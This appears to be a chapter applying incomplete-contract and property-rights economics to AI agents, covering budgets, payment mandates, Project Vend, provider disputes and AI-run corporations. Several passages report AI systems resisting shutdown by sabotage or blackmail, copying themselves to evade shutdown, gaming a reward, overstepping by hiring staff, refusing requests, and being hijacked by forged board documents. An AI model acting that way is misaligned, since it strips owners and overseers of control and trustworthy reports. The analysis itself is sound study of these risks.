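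A platform can't apply separate rules to agents unless it can recognise them, but an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so a provider has a reason to avoid identification if it brings no benefit. Certified delegation would give identified agents protected access, so honest identification would no longer put their providers at a disadvantage. Under ByteDance's protocol, developers are asked for permission, but a careful agent has no protection if a developer refuses without a reason.

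### Uses of data that nobody foresaw

When the retailer revokes a token, the agent cannot read anything more, but its provider may still have copies of what it has read. Suppose the agent has answered the retailer's mail for two years and the provider has kept the messages. The provider notices that customers' questions to several hundred retailers show which products will soon be in demand, and it wants to sell forecasts, which its contract with the retailer does not mention.

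As with the weaver's lease, a general clause can settle the matter even if nobody foresaw it. If the provider may use the messages only to run the retailer's agent, it needs the retailer's consent for any other use. If it may use them for anything the contract doesn't forbid, it can sell the forecasts.

The clause is harder to enforce for data than for a room. The retailer can lock its mailbox, but it can't lock a copy on someone else's server and probably can't see what happens to that copy. The retailer may therefore have formal authority over new uses of the messages while the provider has real authority.

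A lawsuit against Perplexity concerns this kind of control. In November 2026, users filed a proposed class action alleging that Comet collected their browsing histories and sent them to the company's servers even after they had opted out (Kim 2026, *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*). No court has yet ruled on the allegation. Users would find it similarly hard to check ByteDance's assurance that it doesn't train on their data.

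*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats accessing data, drawing inferences from it, using tools and acting as separate rights. Ordinary access control covers only the first. A token that lets the agent read the shop's mail doesn't determine whether the provider may use that mail to infer next month's demand, so the retailer has to settle that in its contract with the provider.

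The retailer can't decide alone whether the provider may put the messages to a new use. Customers wrote many of them and may have a right under privacy law to object. The marketplace's terms may also restrict what sellers do with buyers' details. The retailer can't give the provider rights that it doesn't have, just as an agent acting under a delegation right gets no powers that the account lacks.

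Control over future uses also affects how much the retailer invests in the system now. Suppose it could spend 30 on detailed notes about its suppliers and products that would make the agent's work worth 50 more to it. If the provider later used the notes to help competing shops, the gain might fall to 25, and a retailer who expected this wouldn't spend the 30. A clause against such use helps only if the retailer thinks it could detect a breach. The retailer may do better to keep the notes on its own server and let the agent read only what each task requires, so that the provider has less to copy.

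The provider's investment in developing the forecasts also matters. If the provider needed every shop's consent, each shop could hold out for a large payment. But a forecast based on several hundred shops is only slightly worse without one of them, so the provider can ask for consent and leave out the shops that refuse.

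## Budgets, compute and model access

The kitchenware retailer's agent also has a payment card and a cloud server. Suppose the retailer lets it spend $2,000 a month on stock. This is a specific right, though using it well may take a lot of judgement. Somebody else still has to decide whether to raise the limit before Christmas, what to do with $600 left over from a quiet month, and when to freeze the card. They also have to make similar decisions about the server's computing capacity.

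| Decision | Card | Cloud server |
|---|---|---|
| Use it up to the limit | Agent | Agent |
| Raise the limit | Retailer, as far as the card issuer allows | Retailer, as far as the cloud company allows |
| Put what is left to another use | Retailer | Retailer |
| Stop it at once | Retailer or card issuer | Retailer or cloud company |
| Resell what is left | Does not arise | Retailer, if the cloud company's terms permit it |

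An agent's control over a budget depends on the wording of the instruction as much as on the limit. If a retailer tells an agent to spend up to $2,000 a month on stock, the agent can't put a leftover $600 into advertising, but it can if it is told to run the shop on $2,000 a month. In the second case, the agent decides every use of the money that its instructions leave open, until the retailer takes the money back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy describe a subordinate in a similar position, whose boss can always overturn her decisions.

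A spending limit on the card also doesn't restrict what the agent can promise. An agent with access to the retailer's email could order a year's supply of baking tins on invoice without using the card. The retailer might have to pay, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract that no person has reviewed. The retailer therefore needs a limit on commitments as well as on card payments.

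### What a payment protocol grants

Online card payments are usually designed for a person to approve each purchase. Two protocols published in September 2025 adapt them for agents. Under one of them, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, the agent gives the seller a token instead of a card number. The token works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date.

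Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed statements called mandates. If the user is present, he signs a cart mandate listing the exact goods and the price. If he will be away, he signs an intent mandate beforehand, which might let the agent spend up to $300 on baking tins before Friday. A payment mandate shows the card network and the issuer that an agent took part.

All of these are specific rights. A cart mandate leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, while an intent mandate may let it choose the supplier, product and time of purchase. The agent cannot raise its own limit under either mandate, because the retailer would have to sign a new one.

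The signature also makes the retailer's authorisation verifiable. If the agent spends $400 under a $300 mandate, the retailer can prove that the agent overspent. But the mandate proves only what the agent was allowed to buy, so it doesn't help the retailer if the agent spends $300 on tins that nobody wants. The on-board computers in trucking did more, because they showed how well a driver treated the truck.

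### Who can stop the server

A server left running costs more every hour, so a budget has to take effect quickly. Many cloud budgets only send alerts. Google Cloud warns customers that setting a budget does not cap their spending. Amazon Web Services lets customers attach actions to a budget, such as stopping certain servers, but it updates billing figures only a few times a day. If an AI agent starts ten servers at $30 an hour each and the next update is 12 hours away, it will spend $3,600 before the budget can stop them.

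A quota limits use in advance, because Amazon refuses to start a server that would take the customer over it. Amazon also decides whether to grant a request for a higher quota.

Cloud companies also let the retailer grant each permission separately, so it can allow the agent to restart the website but not to delete customer records. The permission to grant permissions needs the most care, because an agent that can create new credentials may be able to give itself everything the retailer withheld.

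The price of computing capacity depends partly on who can take it away. Amazon sells spare capacity at a discount but keeps the right to take the machine back with two minutes' warning. The retailer could use this capacity for overnight sales forecasts, which can wait, and pay the full rate for the server that runs the shop, even though the two machines may be identical.

Amazon's terms generally bar customers from reselling its services, though customers may sell some kinds of long-term reservation on Amazon's marketplace. An agent told to cut costs in July might sell a reservation that the retailer will need in December. If the agent may manage the server but nobody has mentioned reservations, the retailer should decide whether to sell one, and it can keep that decision by withholding the agent's permission to sell.

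An agent is also more dangerous with both the card and the server than with either alone. It could rent a second server from another company and copy its software there, so turning off the first server would not stop it. One person should therefore be able to freeze the card and shut down the server at the same time. Hart and Moore would give complementary assets a single owner to encourage investment, but the reason here is that either control can fail without the other.

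### A shop run by an AI agent

Anthropic tried giving an agent this kind of discretion in an experiment called Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems.

Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who wrote to it on the office messaging system. People still did the physical work and, in effect, the purchasing. Claudius was not told that its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff supplied the goods and filled the fridge.

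According to Anthropic's report of June 2025, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius ignored a customer who offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

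These losses came from pricing and discounts, which Claudius had the authority to decide, and none required it to exceed its budget. The budget limited how much Anthropic could lose but did not improve Claudius's decisions.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius used newer models and had better tools, including records of customers and item costs. The business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared.

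Anthropic gave the chief executive, Seymour Cash, little of the credit and thought the procedures and tools had helped more. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Seymour Cash arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour Cash and Claudius, the agent it supervised, ran on similar models and were both too eager to please people. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Seymour Cash had formal authority over Claudius but was a poor check on it because it made the same mistakes.

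Nobody had foreseen some of the decisions in the second phase. The agents wanted to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When a customer reported shoplifting, Claudius offered him a job as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Nobody had given Claudius the right to hire people or thought to forbid it, and it acted as though it had permission.

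Customers also found that they could take over the agents' authority by talking. The Wall Street Journal ran a Claudius shop in its newsroom in late 2025 and lost more than $1,000. A reporter forged board documents that suspended Seymour Cash's powers and barred the shop from making a profit, and the agents accepted them and gave the stock away. The reporter held no right over the shop, but the agents had no reliable way to check who did. A cryptographically signed mandate is much harder to forge than board documents, so a retailer should require one for changes to the agent's powers as well as for payments.

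These results come from a few small shops, and many of the customers were trying to make the agents fail. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones Anthropic used, so the losses are weak evidence of how well an agent would run a shop now. The difference between the two phases is more informative, because it came partly from changes in procedure that would help with any model.

### When the provider withdraws the model

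The retailer can freeze the card and shut down the server, but it can't keep the model running if the provider decides to stop it. The provider may also retire the model, change how it behaves, raise the price or forbid a use it once permitted. Any of these can lead to hold-up if the retailer has already spent money adapting its business to that model.

Suppose the retailer can spend 35 on tests and instructions that would make the agent's work worth 50 more, spread evenly over the next ten months. With any other model, only 10 of the 50 would remain. Suppose also that the provider can change its price at any time, and that the retailer and provider split the gain from continuing equally. The retailer then keeps the 10 and half of the other 40, which is 30 in total, so it doesn't spend the 35.

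A contract could solve this by fixing the price and the service for the first five months. The retailer would then keep the full 25 for those months and 15 for the rest, or 40 in total. The retailer could instead write instructions that suit other models. If 30 of the 50 would remain after a change of provider, it would again keep 40, without any promise from the provider.

A small retailer pays the same list price as thousands of others, so its provider is unlikely to single it out. The greater risk is a change that affects every customer, such as the retirement of a model. Anthropic, for example, promises in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. This gives a customer time to test a replacement but no right to keep using the old one. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which means the provider can act against one of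 them alone.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, had such a contract with OpenAI. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, according to *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for, and that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

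OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that its upcoming model, Astra, made compliance more important.

The right to cancel was a specific right that depended on an event, like the provisions that shift control in venture capital contracts. OpenAI had reason to want such a right because no contract can list everything a customer might do with a model's output. OpenAI could tolerate the gaps in its contract while Cursor was independent, but after the purchase a competitor would decide how to use them.

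The shutoff didn't happen. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new shutoff date, as Clubic reports, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and gives Grok Build access to the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

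As Grossman and Hart's model would predict, the two sides reached an agreement, and the threat to end the trade could affect only its terms. OpenAI obtained stronger protections. But because the price is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it also used Cursor's dependence to charge more, which would be hold-up, or only wanted the assurances it had asked for.

OpenAI may have needed the deal too. Clubic repeats unconfirmed suggestions from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

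The bargaining was costly, contrary to the model's assumption. For three months, developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor didn't know whether they would have to change tools. The refusal to supply future models may have been the more serious threat, because a coding tool limited to last summer's models soon loses customers in a field that moves this fast.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

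In autumn 2025 a dispute began over Anthropic's say in how a customer used Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions for a new deployment and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

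The existing terms had always prohibited both uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The parties were therefore arguing over who would fill the gaps in the next contract, not over a gap in the old one. The new clause would have given the department every use the law allowed, just as the weaver could use his room for anything the lease didn't forbid.

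Anthropic argued that the law left too much unaddressed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

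The department held that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting in February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The government later argued that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

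Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

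In the property-rights model, each side can only walk away, but the Department of War could also damage Anthropic's business with other government contractors. Anthropic estimated that the contracts at risk were worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A threat like that lowers the other side's disagreement payoff far below what it would get if it lost only the one customer. Anthropic also pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, which suggests that the department couldn't replace Claude immediately.

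The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the designation did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. The court also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

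In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns an adversary who might compromise a system, while the second covers "any person". The majority concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under the second law too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

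In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

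### Control through training

The two courts also took different views of how much control a provider keeps after delivering a model. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use, and its restrictions were only promises in a contract. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

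The appeals court nevertheless found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court cited times when Claude had refused requests. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which was not tailored to government work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The district court had found no sign of malice or even negligence in this.

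The appeals court's point about training applies to every provider. Nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, so the contract can't specify which ones the agent must carry out. In practice, the provider's training of the model settles many of these cases. An "all lawful uses" clause would give the department formal authority over every lawful request, but the model might still refuse some of them. The provider would then have real authority that it never asked for in the contract and might not want.

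The retailer is in the same position on a smaller scale. Its contract may let the agent answer any customer, but the model may still refuse to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The retailer can't retrain the model, but it can test the agent on the questions its customers ask and keep a second provider ready.

### Whether an agent could own the assets

So far the card, the server and the model have each belonged to a person or a company. The law does not currently allow an agent to hold title itself. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own property or sue, and whatever it buys belongs to whoever it acts for. A 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the possibility of "electronic person" status for some robots, but the EU has not created such a status. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

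Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, so an AI system can't take a director's place there. People can delegate a great deal to an agent, but the directors remain responsible for the company.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company called the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. The A-corp would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

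Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other AIs. The manager might let one AI order stock worth up to $500 and let another only read the accounts.

The proposal is mainly a way to find out who is responsible when an AI causes harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who asks an AI app to speed up his internet connection. The app makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AIs from other companies, and one of these systems connects him to a defence contractor's network. Nobody can tell which one made the connection. If each action had to carry a certificate, investigators could trace the action to an A-corp and its owners, who would be responsible if they could reasonably have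 prevented the harm.

The second purpose is to influence the AIs themselves. An AI needs resources to pursue its goals, so an AI that controls an A-corp would avoid harmful acts that could make the A-corp lose its property. It would also share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the money. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect each A-corp to become a stable unit that responds to legal penalties. Their argument requires only that AIs make decisions in pursuit of goals, not that they be conscious.

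This argument for AI control of assets differs from the one in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, and it addresses the objection that an agent with no share of the gains has no reason to invest. In an A-corp, control over property gives the AI a reason to invest even if it receives no income, provided it wants things that property can buy.

An AI may have no stable goal beyond its current task, since its aims can change with its instructions and two copies of the same model can pursue different tasks. In that case, a fine on its A-corp won't deter it. The fine would still reach the owners, but an ordinary rule making people liable for their agents would do the same without a new kind of company.

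If an AI has goals of its own, its control of property is dangerous. Arbel and colleagues discuss the risks of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so, and of people gradually losing power to AIs. Under the property-rights theory, the gradual loss could happen without treachery. An AI that controls money, servers and contracts has a better disagreement payoff than one that has to ask for them, so people have to offer it more to get what they want.

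If the owner can take the certificate back at any time, the AI's control lasts only as long as he permits, and it has less to lose from a fine. If he can't, the AI has a strong reason to protect the A-corp's property, but nobody can easily stop it when its goals turn out to be bad.

### Assets that nobody can trace to an owner

The A-corp is meant to ensure that every AI has an identifiable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, asks what the law should do when an AI has none. His example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, sends them to subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. If all record of its owner were lost, the newsletter could keep running.

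Some owners might lose the record of their ownership on purpose. A tax-filing program with no known owner could avoid tax on its income and charge less than its competitors. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised the related problem of agents that create other agents without being told to. He thinks nobody would own the new ones.

Fagan thinks existing property law can deal with most of this. If an AI can be traced to its creator, Fagan would apply the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. The creator then keeps the income, and so has a reason to invest, but also remains accountable. He would also apply accession to an untraceable AI on a physical server that only one person or company uses, making that user the AI's owner.

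Deciding who owns an untraceable AI in the cloud is harder, because the server belongs to a company that rents space to thousands of customers. Fagan prefers first possession, the rule that an ownerless thing belongs to whoever takes it first. The new owner would be the first party to gain decrypted access to the AI and take custody of it. If capturing the AI isn't worth the trouble, perhaps because it does more harm than good, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

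First possession would also discourage people from hiding their ownership, because someone who disowns a profitable program to avoid tax could lose it to the first stranger who breaks into it. But rewarding strangers for breaking into encrypted software could also lead them to target programs that have legitimate owners. Someone would first have to decide that an AI really was untraceable, and a thief would have every reason to claim that it was. The new owner might also become liable for harm the AI had already done, in which case only a large bounty would persuade anyone to take it.

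The cloud company can turn off the server whether or not anybody owns the program. It has little reason to do so while the bills are paid, and it may not know that the customer has gone. An ownerless program also needs somewhere to keep its money. American banks have to identify their customers, so such a program is most likely to survive on anonymous payment systems. Fagan expects these systems to create the opportunities for avoiding tax.

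## Bounded tasks and open-ended mandates

How much the retailer's agent decides depends on its job as well as its permissions. A bounded deliverable is a job whose instructions fix the result and the permitted means in advance, such as restocking forty named products from three named suppliers whenever fewer than ten of a product remain. An open-ended mandate is a goal with few instructions about the means, such as raising the shop's profit this year. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote a more extreme mandate, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

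The retailer has the residual control rights in both cases, because it can change the instructions or take back the agent's access. In practice, it can use those rights only for decisions it hears about in time, so the agent exercises more of the retailer's residual control when its job leaves more decisions open. An agent that restocks shelves chooses among three suppliers, while an agent that has to raise profit chooses what to sell, what to charge, whom to buy from and which complaints to settle. Many of the second agent's choices will take effect before the retailer learns of them.

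The number of open decisions is only a rough guide, because one gap can matter more than a hundred others, as in prison contracts.

### What a prison contract leaves out

Some American governments pay private companies to run prisons. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, use the property-rights theory to ask when a government should do this and when it should use its own employees.

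The contracts can be very detailed, drawing on 463 standards from the American Correctional Association that cover subjects from meals to bookkeeping. But the standard on physical force requires little more than that guards use it as a last resort, for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes, and never as punishment. The standards also specify little about the quality of the guards. One company's contract to run a migrant detention centre let it hire former warehouse guards.

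In the model, the government pays a fixed price for a basic service. The prison's manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality, so that

quality = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

cost = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the quality and cost without any new ideas. The cost saving is c(e), and the resulting harm to quality is b(e). The value of the improvements, net of the cost of carrying them out, is β(i). (This β is unrelated to the one in Aghion and Tirole's model.) The contract covers none of these ideas. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1.

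A contractor has residual control over the prison while the contract lasts, even if the government owns the building. He can hire cheaper guards without asking anyone, so he keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm this does. But he has no reason to start a better training programme for prisoners unless the government pays extra for it. They bargain over the payment, and he gets half the programme's value.

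A government employee who runs the prison needs permission to carry out either kind of idea, so she bargains over the saving minus the harm. She keeps a share s of the net gain, which is at most a half, and less if the government can replace her and still use part of her idea.

| Who runs the prison | Cuts costs until | Improves quality until |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal manager | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
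| Contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Government employee | s[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | sβ′(i) = 1 |

For example, let c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = 2√e, and let the government employee keep a quarter of the net gain. Cost-cutting then has these results:

| Who runs the prison | Effort | Saving | Harm to quality | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal manager | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Contractor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
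| Government employee | 0.06 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

(In the original model, harm rises at least in proportion to effort. The example drops this assumption to keep the numbers simple, but the three effort levels come in the same order.)

The contractor's cuts save 8 and do harm worth 4, so once he has found them, the government can't gain by paying him to reverse them. The waste comes from his search, which costs 4 and uses up the entire net benefit. The government employee hardly looks for savings, but the few she finds leave a larger net gain.

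The contractor does better when there is a lot of room to improve quality. If β(i) = 4√i, quality improvements yield a net gain of 3 under the contractor and 1.75 under the government. Including cost-cutting, the totals are 3 and 2.19. If improvements are worth only half as much, the totals are 0.75 under the contractor and 0.88 under the government, so the government should run the prison itself.

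The comparison also depends on how easily the government can replace its employee. If she were hard enough to replace that she kept half of the net gain instead of a quarter, she would work as hard on quality as the contractor does, and the government would do better in both examples. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* objects that Hart and colleagues simply assume government managers are easier to replace. It attributes the managers' weak incentives to softer budgets, which it traces to their lack of control rights.

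By this reasoning, contractors suit refuse collection, where hiring cheap staff does little harm, and weapons development, where performance requirements limit the harm and new ideas are valuable. Hart and colleagues would keep maximum-security prisons public, because preventing violence is crucial there and it is hard to specify when guards may use force. The case for contractors is stronger in halfway houses and youth facilities, where they think new ideas may matter more and violence is a smaller problem.

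The evidence from prisons was thin. In Tennessee, one private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two public ones. But the prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and the state rated all three highly.

Foreign policy is the closest of their examples to an open-ended mandate. If a private company ran the State Department under contract, the government would have to renegotiate whenever it changed its policy towards a country, and the company could charge heavily each time. Someone who expects to keep changing what a job involves therefore has good reason to keep residual control over it.

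The prison model can also apply to a company that supplies an AI agent, though Hart and colleagues did not consider that case. Say the retailer pays a fixed monthly fee for an agent that answers customers within an hour. The provider pays for the computing, so it gains by using a cheaper model for difficult complaints, and the retailer may not notice the worse answers until sales fall. Competition would limit this if retailers could judge the quality of the answers. If they could not, a retailer could choose the model and pay for the computing itself, so the provider would no longer save money by using a cheaper one.

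### An objective as an incomplete contract

A gap in a prison contract lets the contractor follow his own interests. Gaps in an AI system's objective can cause similar problems even if the system began with no interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an objective with such gaps is an incomplete contract.

Their main example is the reward function, a rule that scores a system's behaviour during training so that the system learns to do what scores well. OpenAI once rewarded a system for earning points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a few targets that gave points and never finished the race.

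Developers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons people leave gaps in contracts. They can't foresee every circumstance, and covering even those they foresee takes a lot of work. They may know what they want but have no way to train a system to do it, just as the parties to a contract may want something they can't verify. They may also plan to revise the reward later, as a buyer and seller may plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of expecting to write a complete one.

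*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose developers also have the problem of translating complex human values into rewards. It describes the implications for these models as underexplored.

One remedy in the property-rights theory is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of its decisions. This may be the principal's best option if the agent's non-contractible decisions matter more than the principal's. For an AI system, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret the sale as giving the system a reward that reflects everything that matters to the business. A system that labels photographs on a social network might be rewarded for advertising revenue, staff recruitment and good publicity as well as for accurate labels.

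This is a sale only in a limited sense. A skipper who buys a yacht gets both its income and the right to decide where it sails. The photo-labelling system would get a broader score, but the company would keep the servers and the right to shut the system down. The arrangement therefore resembles a transfer of residual income more than one of residual control. The broader score would also be incomplete. An agent told to raise this year's profit has a broader objective than one told to restock shelves, but it may still damage the shop's reputation in ways that don't affect profit until next year.

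A strong reward for measurable results may also draw effort away from work that can't be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who make this argument, give the example of a school that pays teachers according to test scores and gets less creative teaching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if it is to cooperate with other drivers. By the same reasoning, an agent that a retailer tells to cut refunds by a fifth may reject justified complaints, just as the prison contractor saved money on guards.

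Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because law and custom fill the gaps. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that nobody mentioned, because she expects that if she broke it she would have to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what law and custom require, and they doubt that developers could build in all the rules.

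The example, from 2018, is slightly out of date, because a language model trained on a great deal of human writing can probably tell that it shouldn't break the vase. But the person carrying boxes also has something to lose if she breaks it, and the model may not.

### Where economic models of agents may fail

The property-rights theory describes people who know what they want and act on it. Hadfield and Koh warn against simply replacing the people in economic models with AI agents. They note that AI systems might seem to fit the theory's description, since developers build them to achieve objectives and some experiments have found that language models make choices consistent with the standard theory of rational choice.

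One reason is lack of evidence. Other experiments cast doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. In an earlier version of the chapter, Hadfield and Koh write that few researchers have studied whether the models have stable beliefs or how the models revise their beliefs. AI systems also change so quickly that findings about one generation may not apply to the next. Even small differences between AI agents and people could have large effects when many agents interact.

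Another reason is that developers can't be sure what a trained system is trying to achieve. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to put security flaws into computer code. When a user complained about a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin, although nobody had trained it to give such advice.

Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, while developers may be able to design agents that never shirk. If so, the retailer wouldn't have to check that its agent was working hard, but it would still have to check which goal the agent was pursuing, since an agent that works hard towards the wrong goal can do more damage than a lazy one.

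### Whether an agent needs control of its own

In the property-rights theory, ownership protects the owner's investment, such as a mine manager's work on new methods. An AI agent with no stake of its own loses nothing when someone takes back its access, so it needs no such protection. The main reason to let it decide what its instructions leave open would then be that it has better information than the retailer or can act faster. This conclusion extends a theory about people to AI agents, and each of its premises is open to challenge.

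Ownership does more than protect investment. Trucking firms own trucks partly to avoid haggling over return loads, and in Hart's later theory ownership matters even if nobody has invested anything. The prison model also shows that residual control can lead to too much investment of a harmful kind. But these points give an agent little claim to control. A retailer seldom has to haggle with its own agent, and it has its own investments to protect, such as its stock, reviews and the notes it has written for the agent.

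The premise that an agent has no stake is less secure. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell point out that when a system's reward differs from what people want, the two sides are in conflict because each pursues its own goal. A powerful system might even resist a change to its reward, and people would then have to give it a reason to accept, much as a buyer pays a supplier to renegotiate. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

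An agent that behaves like this may well have a stake in what happens to it. But control over assets would help it pursue a goal nobody intended it to have, which is a reason to give it less control.

The company that supplies the agent also has a stake, since it may spend money adapting the agent to the shop and worry that the retailer will copy the result and leave. A long contract would protect the supplier, and so would keeping the software on its own computers. Neither requires the agent to control the shop's prices or money.

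Hadfield and Koh discuss a different reason for an agent to have assets. If the law made agents legal persons, people harmed by an agent could sue it, and courts would need something to seize. But this only requires that money be available to pay damages, and the deployer could provide it through insurance or a deposit without letting the agent decide how to use it.

There may also be reasons to give an agent discretion besides information and speed. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by leaving a negotiation to someone who is less eager to reach a deal. Hadfield and Koh note that such negotiators may be easier to find among AI agents, because developers can in theory choose their preferences, though if both sides did this they might miss worthwhile deals. If a supplier presses the retailer to approve $9 for a baking tin, an agent that can't pay more than $8 or consult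 anyone can't give in. The firm limit helps the retailer, and such a limit is easier to set in a bounded job than in an open-ended one.

The argument from information also needs qualifying, because an agent can send the retailer every message it has read, while a café manager may know things about her customers that she can't put into words. The retailer has no time to read all the messages, so the agent's advantage is often that it can use the same information faster. For a few large decisions, the retailer can take the time to read the relevant messages.

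AI might allow instructions with very few gaps. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the costs of communication and contracting. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, imagines a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any person could understand, and asks who would sign it. An agent could similarly draft its own instructions for ten thousand situations. But a retailer who approves them unread hasn't made the decisions they contain, so the job would be open-ended in practice even though the written instructions make it look bounded.

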